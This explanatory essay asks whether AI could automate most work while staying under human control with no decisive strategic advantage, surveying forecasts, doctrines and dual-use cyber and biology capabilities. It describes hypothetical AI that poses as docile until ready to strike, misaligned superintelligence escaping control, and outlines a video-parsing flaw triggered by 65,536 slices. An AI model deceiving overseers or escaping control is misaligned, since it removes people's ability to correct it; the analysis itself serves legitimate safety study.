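# Could AI Automate Most Work, Stay Under Human Control, and Remain at That Level?

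## What does it mean for automating, controllable AI to be a stable outcome?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing programs, drafting contracts or reading medical scans. Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the tasks people now do. Some expect to then build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

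People who take these plans seriously disagree about where they lead. Many expect AI to take over a large share of human work while people remain in charge of it and no government, company or faction gains enough power from it to overrun everyone else. This is an intermediate outcome, far from both a disappointing technology and a new ruler of the world. Others think the world will skip this level or leave it quickly. They expect AI that can do most work to arrive together with AI that can win wars or escape its owners, or to give way to such AI within a few years.

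That dispute conflates whether the intermediate outcome will come about with whether it would last. "Stable" means that something holds the outcome in place once it arrives. Someone can believe that AI will soon do most office work under reliable human control and still expect the arrangement to end within a decade.

### Four conditions

The full claim has four parts: AI automates broadly, it stays controllable, it gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage, and the resulting state persists. A future can fail one of these and meet the others. *Five Worlds of AI*, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes five futures that are useful test cases.

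Broad automation means that AI does a large share of the paid tasks that people now do, across most occupations. The world called Futurama meets this condition because AI systems there do much of what human experts do today, at a small fraction of the cost and in some domains better than any human. The world called AI-Fizzle does not meet it. That world could come about, for example, if the data and computing power needed rose so steeply with reliability that people remained better value than AI for most jobs. A program that wrote all the world's software and did nothing else would also fail the condition, because it would cover too few occupations. Broad automation doesn't imply any particular level of employment, since people might move to new kinds of work or live off capital or state payments.

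An AI system is controllable if people can direct it, correct it and shut it down, and if it stays within what they authorised it to do. Futurama meets this condition too, because AI remains a tool there. Where a system is too complex to trust, responsible operators confine it to an "operating envelope" that limits the damage even if it behaves like an adversary. Control clearly fails in Paperclipalypse, where AI that is hostile or indifferent to humanity wipes it out. Control also fails in Singularia because people cannot overrule the AI, though they may be delighted with the result. The AI there improves itself without human help and treats people as a benevolent god might, with abundance for all.

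Whether AI counts as controlled depends on how often and how badly it misbehaves. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard to contain, from strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. A faulty program that its operators fix the same afternoon is neither. A world with rare bounded losses of control might still count as controlled.

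Formal authority is not enough, though. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have already lost it. A record of good behaviour does not prove control either. Aaronson and Barak suppose that the AI systems of Paperclipalypse might pose as the docile tools of Futurama until they are ready to strike, so for a while people in either world would see the same thing.

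AI could be very dangerous without breaching the condition about power. Offensive capability is the ability to cause large-scale harm to others, for example by cyberattack, biological weapons or new military technology. A decisive strategic advantage is a stronger condition, a lead large enough for its holder to defeat or subdue all rivals without unacceptable losses. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, notes that the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

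Two nuclear powers that can each destroy the other therefore meet the condition, since neither can attack without risking its own destruction. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, list technologies that some experts think could end such a standoff: defences that stop nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and tightly coordinated swarms of drones. If one state alone had these and could use them with little loss to itself, the condition would fail. Whether the condition holds therefore depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully.

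Large inequalities of wealth are compatible with all this. Zvi notes that once AI can do most labour, the amount of AI computation a country can run becomes a main source of its economic power, even without full strategic dominance. The definition also doesn't cover every threat to stability. A small group able to release an engineered plague would hold no decisive strategic advantage, because it would have no prospect of ruling anybody, but it could still bring the arrangement down. Offensive capability therefore matters both as a means of domination and as a threat to the arrangement's persistence.

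Persistence requires a cause that keeps the other three conditions true. An agreement between governments to limit AI capability would meet this requirement if they could check that everyone observed the limit and kept it in force for decades. The world would reach the intermediate outcome but not stay there if AI did most office work for three years while also doing most of the research on its successors, and those successors then slipped out of human control. There is no agreed length of time that the outcome must last to count as stable, so a forecast that calls it stable is vague unless it specifies a period.

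An outcome can meet all four conditions and still be bad. One example is AI-Dystopia, the last of the five worlds. It rests on technical assumptions similar to Futurama's, but has mass surveillance, heavy job losses, a tiny enriched elite and no human subordinates left to refuse an order. Aaronson and Barak remark that different people might describe the same future as Futurama or as AI-Dystopia. In an August 2025 reading, the 245 forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave the two worlds a combined probability of about 56 per cent.

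### What could hold the level in place

People who expect the intermediate outcome to last can have different mechanisms in mind, and evidence for one mechanism may not support another.

The simplest is a technical plateau, where capability stops rising because the known methods run out. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one called Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Such a plateau may well persist, but narrow applications are not broad automation. To support the intermediate outcome, the limit has to fall above the level at which AI can do most jobs and below the level at which it confers decisive military power or escapes control. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, might also find a way past the limit.

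A technical limit on AI would not necessarily fall within that band, though some views imply that it would. Amadori and colleagues quote the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in an interview that deep learning, the method behind current systems, would keep producing useful results and could automate many jobs without ever amounting to intelligence.

A second mechanism is capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using the AI applications that are safe today. The institute has long warned about superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt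 and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher arrangement, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The two proposals would put the ceiling in different places. Under a treaty, the parties can specify which capabilities are off limits. Under a threat of sabotage, the ceiling is wherever rivals think a bid for dominance begins, and they may disagree about that. *AI Survival Stories*, in a reply to critics, argues that deterrence requires combatants of roughly comparable power, and that humanity may be unable to deter AI vastly more powerful than itself. The same reasoning plausibly applies to a state that is far enough ahead of the others, so sabotage would have to work before any state gained such a lead.

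On the remaining reading, capability keeps rising while the political and economic order around it lasts. Futurama is somewhat like this. People get used to machines that prove hard theorems, as they got used to losing to computers at chess, and defenders use AI to harden their systems against attackers who also use AI. This kind of stability doesn't depend on a lucky limit on capability or a bargain between rivals, but it makes the other conditions much harder to meet. Engineers have to learn to control each new generation of AI, and armies have to find a balance with each new generation of weapons, whereas at a fixed level of capability they would have to do so only once.

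Real cases may mix these mechanisms, and it may be hard to tell how much each contributed, even afterwards. Aaronson and Barak compare AI-Fizzle with nuclear power, whose early promise remains mostly unrealised, and note that many people would blame politics and society for that more than engineering.

### A useful window

The intermediate level could matter a great deal even if it doesn't last. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development, where systems are capable enough to radically improve society's ability to deal with dangerous AI but, given the countermeasures people have taken, cannot yet disempower humanity. He wants to improve society's ability to make new levels of AI safe, track and forecast the risks, and restrain the development of AI capabilities.

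Carlsmith's argument rests on two feedback loops. In one, capable AI speeds up work on still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can safely employ to strengthen their safeguards, which lets them safely use more capable AI. He thinks disaster is likely if AI labour drives the capability loop while safety work has to wait for human researchers, at least where the technical problem is hard and nobody exercises much restraint. The sweet spot is the period for using AI to strengthen safeguards, so a society capable of only limited restraint should exercise it then. Pausing earlier would mean having weaker AI help, and pausing later would mean working alongside systems that could already take over.

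Carlsmith himself notes a weakness in this reasoning, that the capacity for restraint may not be fixed. Early pauses could make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built the mechanisms for it. A developer that races to the edge of the zone and promises to stop at the last moment also gives others reason to doubt it. The zone is dangerous while it lasts, since AI that is useful for safety research is probably good enough to accelerate capability research too. Better countermeasures could widen the zone, and AI could help build them. Even so, Carlsmith is unsure that humanity will benefit from such a zone, and especially unsure that it would do so for long.

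His window overlaps with the intermediate outcome but is not a short version of it, because AI could be excellent at safety research before it was useful in most occupations. The definition also concerns what AI might do to humanity as a whole, and does not cover the possibility that one state uses obedient AI to subdue the rest.

### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori and colleagues collected public statements by researchers, executives and commentators and sorted their views into three doctrines. The doctrines differ mainly on how fast AI will progress, whether people can keep control of it, and what it will do to the military balance.

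Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence soon, some as early as 2026 to 2029. In their view, once AI systems do the research on their successors, human researchers will no longer set the pace, and an actor who reaches that point with a small lead will see it grow. They expect the leader to then apply AI to weapons and gain the ability to neutralise every opponent easily. This sequence depends on the operators keeping control of the superintelligence they have built.

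The extinction doctrine also assumes that AI will advance quickly and become enormously powerful, but not that it will stay under human control. Its adherents believe that nobody is on course to solve the technical problem of ensuring that AI acts on its operators' goals (the alignment problem) before superintelligence arrives. They also believe that once a misaligned superintelligence is running, nobody can regain control of it or change its goals. It might turn on people suddenly, or organisations might gradually hand over their decisions until no human could take them back. Despite the doctrine's name, Amadori and colleagues also include futures in which humanity survives in permanent subjection.

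According to the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks and performs them faster and more cheaply, but the world remains recognisable. Sovereign states still exist, the concepts of labour and capital still apply, and people take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Adherents mostly expect slower progress, and they do not expect AI to produce a military technology that would let one actor defeat all others. Amadori and colleagues say little directly about control in this doctrine, and mostly leave it implied by the expectation that AI will cause no catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

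They did not build the taxonomy around the four conditions, so matching one to the other takes some interpretation.

| Condition | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad automation | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, though some adherents expect only partial automation |
| Controllable AI | Accepts | Denies | Accepts |
| No decisive strategic advantage | Denies: the first actor with superintelligence gains it | Denies in takeover scenarios: the AI itself gains it | Accepts |
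| Persistence | Denies | Denies | Accepts |

Both of the more pessimistic doctrines allow for the intermediate outcome as a temporary stage. Someone who holds either could agree that AI will do most office work under human control for a year or two before superintelligence arrives. They would then disagree with the replacement doctrine only about what follows that stage.

The taxonomy is least developed on that point. The one general reason that Amadori and colleagues report for expecting the level to hold is slow progress, but two of the most prominent people in the category expect the opposite. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, both predict dramatic progress within a few years. Both have also written essays in which AI automates most jobs and accelerates science without completely upending the geopolitical and economic order. They cannot be counting on a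 plateau, so the futures they describe require either restraint in developing AI or an order that can absorb a great deal of change.

Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts straddle their categories. The doctrines are therefore more useful for naming positions than for grouping people. Leopold Aschenbrenner (dominance), Eliezer Yudkowsky (extinction) and Yann LeCun (replacement) fit fairly cleanly. But many who expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe, and some who expect extinction agree that superpowers will race and see that race as another reason to expect extinction. Amodei appears under all three headings. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* serves as evidence for two of them, because it describes a prosperous and familiar world and also expresses the hope that democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage. Altman wrote in 2015 that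 AI might wipe out humanity while pursuing some unrelated goal.

Sorting futures by how they end also makes intermediate cases hard to classify. A commenter on *Five worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a discussion of the blog post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scheme groups futures by outcome and then picks representatives that lie far apart. The same objection could be made to the three doctrines. A world in which one country's controllable AI gave it a large but not decisive military lead is plausible, yet it wouldn't fit clearly under either dominance or replacement.

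The taxonomy also comes from people who take a side in the debate. Amadori and Andrea Miotti work at ControlAI, which campaigns for laws that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. Eva Behrens and Gabriel Alfour work at Conjecture, an AI company that also wants to restrict superintelligence and whose co-founder, Connor Leahy, directs ControlAI's work in the United States. Their position need not distort the descriptions, which rest on quotations that anyone can check, but it shows in the emphasis. The 2025 paper closes with an appeal for urgent international coordination. The version that Amadori and colleagues published in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, keeps the taxonomy but replaces the appeal with a warning that countries with different doctrines might come into conflict. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*,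 the same team's separate model of superpower rivalry, concentrates on fast progress. It treats a plateau short of automated AI research in less detail, on the ground that no single factor would then decide events.

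## Why do some expect AI to automate most work without upending the world?

People who expect this outcome mostly argue for one part of it at a time. Some explain why automation would be slow, others why people would stay in charge, and few say much about war. The most developed case comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades but remained tools. They think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea.

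"Normal" here can include serious disruption. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising their view, lists bubbles, monopolies and lost jobs among the things that new technologies normally bring.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI methods from applications and from adoption, because the three move at different speeds. A method is a new technical ability, and an application is a product built on it. Adoption is the long process in which people and organisations change how they work to make use of the product. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give programming as an example, with language models as the method and AI code editors as the application. Individuals then start making simple apps for themselves, and society adapts more deeply only later.

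Something different slows each stage of AI adoption. A model that usually succeeds at a task is not yet reliable enough for a product, since nobody wants a food delivery app that works 80 per cent of the time. Users then have to learn what the product is good for. Organisations and laws change most slowly, because many parties have to act together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild the factories around them.

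AI is also entering an economy that earlier software has already changed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tasks AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks in a job. In law, faster work may simply intensify the contest between opposing sides.

The essay's authors expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep rising quickly, so neither a weak product launch nor a breakthrough should count for or against their view. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in the essay surged, and they complained that these new sympathisers had misunderstood it.

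### Capability and power

Slow adoption alone would not keep people in charge, so Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has to change the world. That power depends on access, money, legal permission and tools, most of which people control. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, they argue that however capable an AI system is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job alone unless society lets it run large experiments on people, and they think society won't.

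They make a similar point about human ability. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors could with much the same brains, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and trained people who also have AI. By that standard, they expect AI to outperform people as decisively as it does in chess at only a few real-world tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, since much of the remaining error is due to chance, which more computation can't remove. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

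Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if people keep the power, much of their work will be controlling AI, just as industrialisation moved many workers from manual labour to running and supervising machines. That work would include specifying what a system should do, checking the results and stopping it when it goes wrong. They expect businesses to want this supervision because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. They also believe that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

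*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, points out a weakness in the analogy with industrialisation. People could turn to brain work when machines took over muscle work, but it is unclear what work would remain when machines take over brain work as well. According to the post, Narayanan himself expects AI to make most of the decisions now made by someone like Apple's Tim Cook. Supervising AI might employ a great many people, but they would hardly be in control if they approved thousands of decisions a day without understanding them.

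### What the slow view leaves open

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects the basis of the argument. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing systems so capable that any claim about what AI cannot do would be irrelevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. It would still need data from the world, experiments that take time, and permission to act. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. The disagreement is over how much a very capable system could do without the cooperation of slow institutions. A system that needs hospitals to buy it will spread slowly,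 but one that can achieve its goals from inside a data centre faces much weaker limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for adoption either, so their case for safety rests on the offence-defence balance and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They make this case in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The paper replies to Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs but rejected their view of danger. It points to automated tools that find software flaws far faster than a person could unaided. These tools have been free to anyone for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because they knew their own systems better.

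But resilience also requires adoption. Schools, hospitals and power grids would have to take up new defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such institutions to adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption may therefore protect jobs but also let attackers get ahead of defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many such systems are badly defended, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the American government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

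Their treatment of rivalry between states has a similar gap. In the newsletter, they argue that a lead of a few months in AI matters little if the benefits take decades to spread. That is plausible for an economy, but they exclude military AI in a footnote. An army might need only a few systems to work, and it can order its own people to use them. The argument gives some reason to expect broad automation under control, but much less reason to expect that nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage.

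Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that the outcome would last. They write that progress will continue past the world they describe, and that they do not know what comes after it. They think trying to find out would be as futile as trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. But they do give a reason to expect the intermediate level to last for decades, which is that the transition itself takes that long. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, disputes even that. It grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

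The economic half of the argument held up fairly well to mid-2026. When Thompson wrote, American growth was ordinary, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked exposed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the slow uptake of "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on a given day. But the example also counts against their argument, because use rose once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The developer had removed a barrier to adoption by redesigning its product, without waiting for users to change their habits.

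### People with short-horizon tools

Boaz Barak, co-author of the five worlds, made a different argument with Ben Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They grant that AI may come to far surpass people in many fields, but argue that this would not let it defeat humanity, because its opponents would be people who also have powerful AI.

They distinguish AI systems with short-term goals from those with long-term goals. A short-term goal produces something that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as steering a company for ten years, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until after the fact. Taking over the world would be a very long-term goal, because it would require planning years ahead and accounting for how large numbers of people would react.

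Barak and Edelman say AI can take control only if powerful AI with long-term goals exists and, in several key fields, no other kind of AI is powerful. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second. If AI with short-term goals is nearly as useful, people can do without the dangerous long-term kind and use the safe short-term kind to defend themselves.

Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until even the best model does no better than the seasonal average. They expect strategy to work the same way, with more intelligence helping little beyond a certain horizon.

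They support this with Swedish data on army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors about 1.2 above it, but the executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that raw cognitive ability is not the key to long-range leadership, since companies would otherwise recruit their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent.

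Some also argue that AI would be hard to train on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. Suppose the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − *p*)^*H*. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, the system gets through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time, but gets through 1,000 steps only about four times in 100,000, which would leave it very little to learn from. In a game it can return to an earlier position and try again, but it cannot do this with a company or a country.

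Barak and Edelman illustrate the result with two companies. In one, a human chief executive uses AI advisers that must explain how each decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a plan that nobody else can understand, and the owners have to trust it. Barak and Edelman doubt that the second company would do much better, or that any sensible board would choose it.

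The Swedish evidence is the weakest part of Barak and Edelman's argument. All the scores are within the ordinary human range, so they are little help in predicting what a mind far outside it could do, and they don't measure the ability to run thousands of copies at once. Boards also choose executives for reasons such as ambition and contacts. One reader objected in the comments that AI needs only one field where deep strategy gives an advantage, so it is up to Barak and Edelman to rule out every such field.

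Chess, which Barak and Edelman discuss in a footnote, is another reason for caution. In the 1990s and 2000s, people paired with chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Engines then grew so strong that the human partner no longer helped. Barak and Edelman can reply that chess is a closed game with nothing chaotic about it, but the example shows that an advantage for human-machine teams can be temporary.

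The argument from training has weakened since 2022, when Barak and Edelman could say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models that reason at length and operate software tools. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, sharply criticised the announcement, noting that the "single prompt" behind the run was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Yet they also counted the run as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

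Barak and Edelman's definition still counts an operating system as a short-term goal, because engineers can test it when it is finished. This protects the core claim, but it also means an AI system could carry out weeks of unsupervised work and count as short-term throughout. People may find that work hard to oversee whether or not the system has plans for the next decade. The argument also covers only AI that acts against humanity. Barak and Edelman expect people to use AI to build deadlier weapons, but they set that use aside.

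### Value in ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett examined the economics in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which the research group Epoch AI published in March 2025. They responded to a common view, held by several heads of AI companies, that AI will matter mainly because it speeds up research.

Their estimate starts from a calculation that only about a fifth of the growth in US output per hour of work since 1988 came from spending on research and development. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. If output per hour grows by 2 per cent a year, research supplies roughly 0.4 percentage points, so doubling that contribution would raise growth only to about 2.4 per cent.

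Automating researchers would not increase research proportionally, because research also needs laboratories, experiments and computing power. Erdil and Barnett add that much of researchers' work involves more than abstract reasoning, such as handling equipment and coordinating with other people, and that AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. They conclude that broad automation would be under way before AI had fully taken over research, and that there is far more money to be made from automating work across the economy, since total wages far exceed the few per cent of output that goes into research.

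If they are right, AI would transform offices and factories in plain view, and governments would have time to respond before one laboratory pulled far ahead in secret. This would make it more likely that the intermediate level exists as a distinct stage. That stage might not be calm, since Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually produce economic growth far faster than any on record.

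The best objection is that economic value is a poor measure of power. The atomic bomb added almost nothing to American output but immediately changed the military balance. An average over all research since 1988 may also be a poor guide to AI research, which could feed back into better AI. The order of events since early 2025 has been less favorable to Erdil and Barnett than their argument suggested. Agents have made some of their most striking advances in writing software, which is a large part of AI research, so AI may speed up that research well before it can do most jobs.

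### The fast version

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei expect a similar outcome, but much sooner. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman predicted that AI would do more and more of people's work, and that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. He treated this mainly as a problem of distribution. He proposed taxing large companies and privately held land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year and distributing the proceeds to all adult citizens. Companies would pay in stock, so that citizens would own part of whatever AI produced. States, markets and property would all remain under this plan.

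Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that even extremely capable AI would not change everything overnight, because progress also depends on things other than intelligence, such as how fast cells grow, what data exist, and the laws that protect people in clinical trials. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. His list of limits closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he expects them to slow AI less because he thinks capable systems will find ways around many of them.

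Neither essay gives much argument that people will keep control. Amodei says he is describing what happens if things go well. He also hopes democracies will gain a lead, which is hard to reconcile with an outcome in which nobody has a decisive strategic advantage.

Altman's and Amodei's views have since diverged somewhat. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that the takeoff had already started, but that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Amodei has become more cautious. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is largely about how powerful AI could go wrong, including through loss of control and the seizure of power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. By his own account, the outcome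 he once described mainly in terms of its benefits now depends on capability restraint.

### A technical ceiling

Some sceptics expect progress from present methods to level off before any of this becomes urgent. Yann LeCun, who helped found modern deep learning, has long argued that a system that produces text one piece at a time will accumulate errors. If each piece has a small chance *e* of going wrong, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows. He also thinks such systems lack a model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise badly to situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. In 2026 both accept that current systems are useful but still deny that larger versions will lead to human-level intelligence.

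The argument about accumulating errors assumes that a system cannot notice a mistake and go back. Thinking models can do both to some extent. In late 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter reported that thinking had improved models' results a great deal in mathematics and programming, where they could check an answer, but hardly at all in writing. Even in programming, when a program generated many solutions and an imperfect checker picked one, results in many realistic cases peaked at about ten attempts and then got worse. Thinking models also did poorly as agents at that time. By May 2026, the same newsletter was crediting agents with long stretches of autonomous work. Developers had found new ways to make progress, which is evidence against a general ceiling in the near term, but not against one at some higher level.

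Most jobs require reliability and the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, which LeCun and Marcus say current systems lack. If they are right about how severe the problem is, AI will fall short of broad automation, and the world will look more like AI-Fizzle than Futurama. LeCun also doesn't expect these limits to be permanent. He left Meta to build different systems, based on models of the world, and he believes that machines will one day reach human-level intelligence through an approach like this.

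## Can the skills that automate work be separated from the skills that attack?

The intermediate outcome would be much easier to reach if developers could build AI that did most jobs but was useless to an attacker. How far they can separate the two sets of skills depends on the field. In software the skills overlap heavily, while in biology turning knowledge into harm still takes a good deal of physical work.

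### The same flaw, repaired or exploited

FFmpeg is a free program that processes video for most large online services. Each video frame consists of slices numbered from zero, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. But nothing limits the number of slices, so an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 of them, and the last one is also numbered 65,535. The program then treats an empty position as part of the picture, writes data where it shouldn't, and crashes.

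Human reviewers and automated tests had missed this flaw for 16 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by their employer, Anthropic, found it with no human help after an initial instruction to look for vulnerabilities. Anyone who understands the flaw could fix it, for instance by making the program reject frames with too many slices, but could also work out what kind of video would crash the program. An attack requires more than that understanding only if the attacker wants more than a crash. Taking over a machine requires an exploit, code that uses a flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that this flaw could be turned into one.

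For a short time AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced in April, did so 181 times. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. They say the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

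If so, a company that sets out to build a better programmer will also get a better attacker. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a blog post from April 2026, disputes this account. It suggests that Anthropic may have used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on cyberattacks. In that case, a developer could skip that training and get a weaker attacker. This is only a suspicion, and outsiders cannot easily check either account.

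But even exploit-building has a defensive use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that a model that can build exploits raises fewer false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Without that skill, software maintainers would have to check more reports by hand. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, finds similar overlaps between attack and defense throughout security work. Researching a target takes much the same skills as monitoring one's own network for threats, and writing malware takes much the same skills as writing security tools.

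The two kinds of skill also overlap inside the models. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmless and hazardous requests in these fields share most of their vocabulary, so a model represents them similarly in its early and middle layers. The representations mostly diverge in the later layers. Trying to delete the hazardous ability can therefore easily damage the related harmless one.

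A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, a step between explaining the flaw and exploiting it. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts to score proofs of concept from 1, which merely shows that an attacker could reach the flaw, to 4, which is nearly a finished attack. They then gave some of these to AI models and asked for exploits. With proofs of concept that scored 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded at 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from nothing. With those that scored 3, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

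The scores therefore measure something real, but any two experts gave the same score only about half the time. In 18 per cent of comparisons, they disagreed about whether a proof of concept belonged on the safe or the risky side of the line. An AI company that wants its model to help with repairs and refuse attacks has to draw the same line automatically, usually without knowing who is asking.

### Biology and the need for hands

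An exploit works as soon as someone runs it, whereas instructions for making a dangerous virus have no effect until someone obtains the materials and equipment and carries out the procedure. Success also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and that written instructions leave out. A model can therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about biology without making its users dangerous, but this is much less true of knowledge about software.

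AI can narrow this gap by giving better advice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, one task for which a novice would otherwise need an experienced colleague. Acting on the advice would still require manual skill and a laboratory.

This barrier exists partly because AI has not yet automated the physical work. Broad automation would eventually include the work of laboratory technicians, using either robots or systems that watch an untrained worker and correct each step. An attacker with access to such a laboratory would need much less skill. The attacker would still have to get materials, and suppliers could screen orders, but biology would lose some of its present advantage over software just as the intermediate outcome arrived.

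### How closely the scores move together

AISI found that models improved in every dangerous domain it measured. In cybersecurity, they went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some expert-level tasks in 2025. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. This fits the idea of a shared underlying ability, but it is weak evidence because developers were putting more money and computing power into everything at once, which would have improved unrelated skills too.

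Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was only two or three months ahead. Epoch could not establish a comparable jump in finding flaws. Companies using Mythos Preview found many more flaws, but they also spent much more on the search. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined.

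Within cybersecurity too, a model that is good at individual steps may not be as good at combining them into a long attack. DeepSeek's V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short security tasks. But it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

So general ability seems to raise offensive and productive skills together, but developers can still push one ahead of the other. The gaps found so far amount to months of progress. A developer that neglected offensive skills might delay them by months, which would help but would not keep those skills out of AI that can do most jobs.

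### Leaving knowledge out of training

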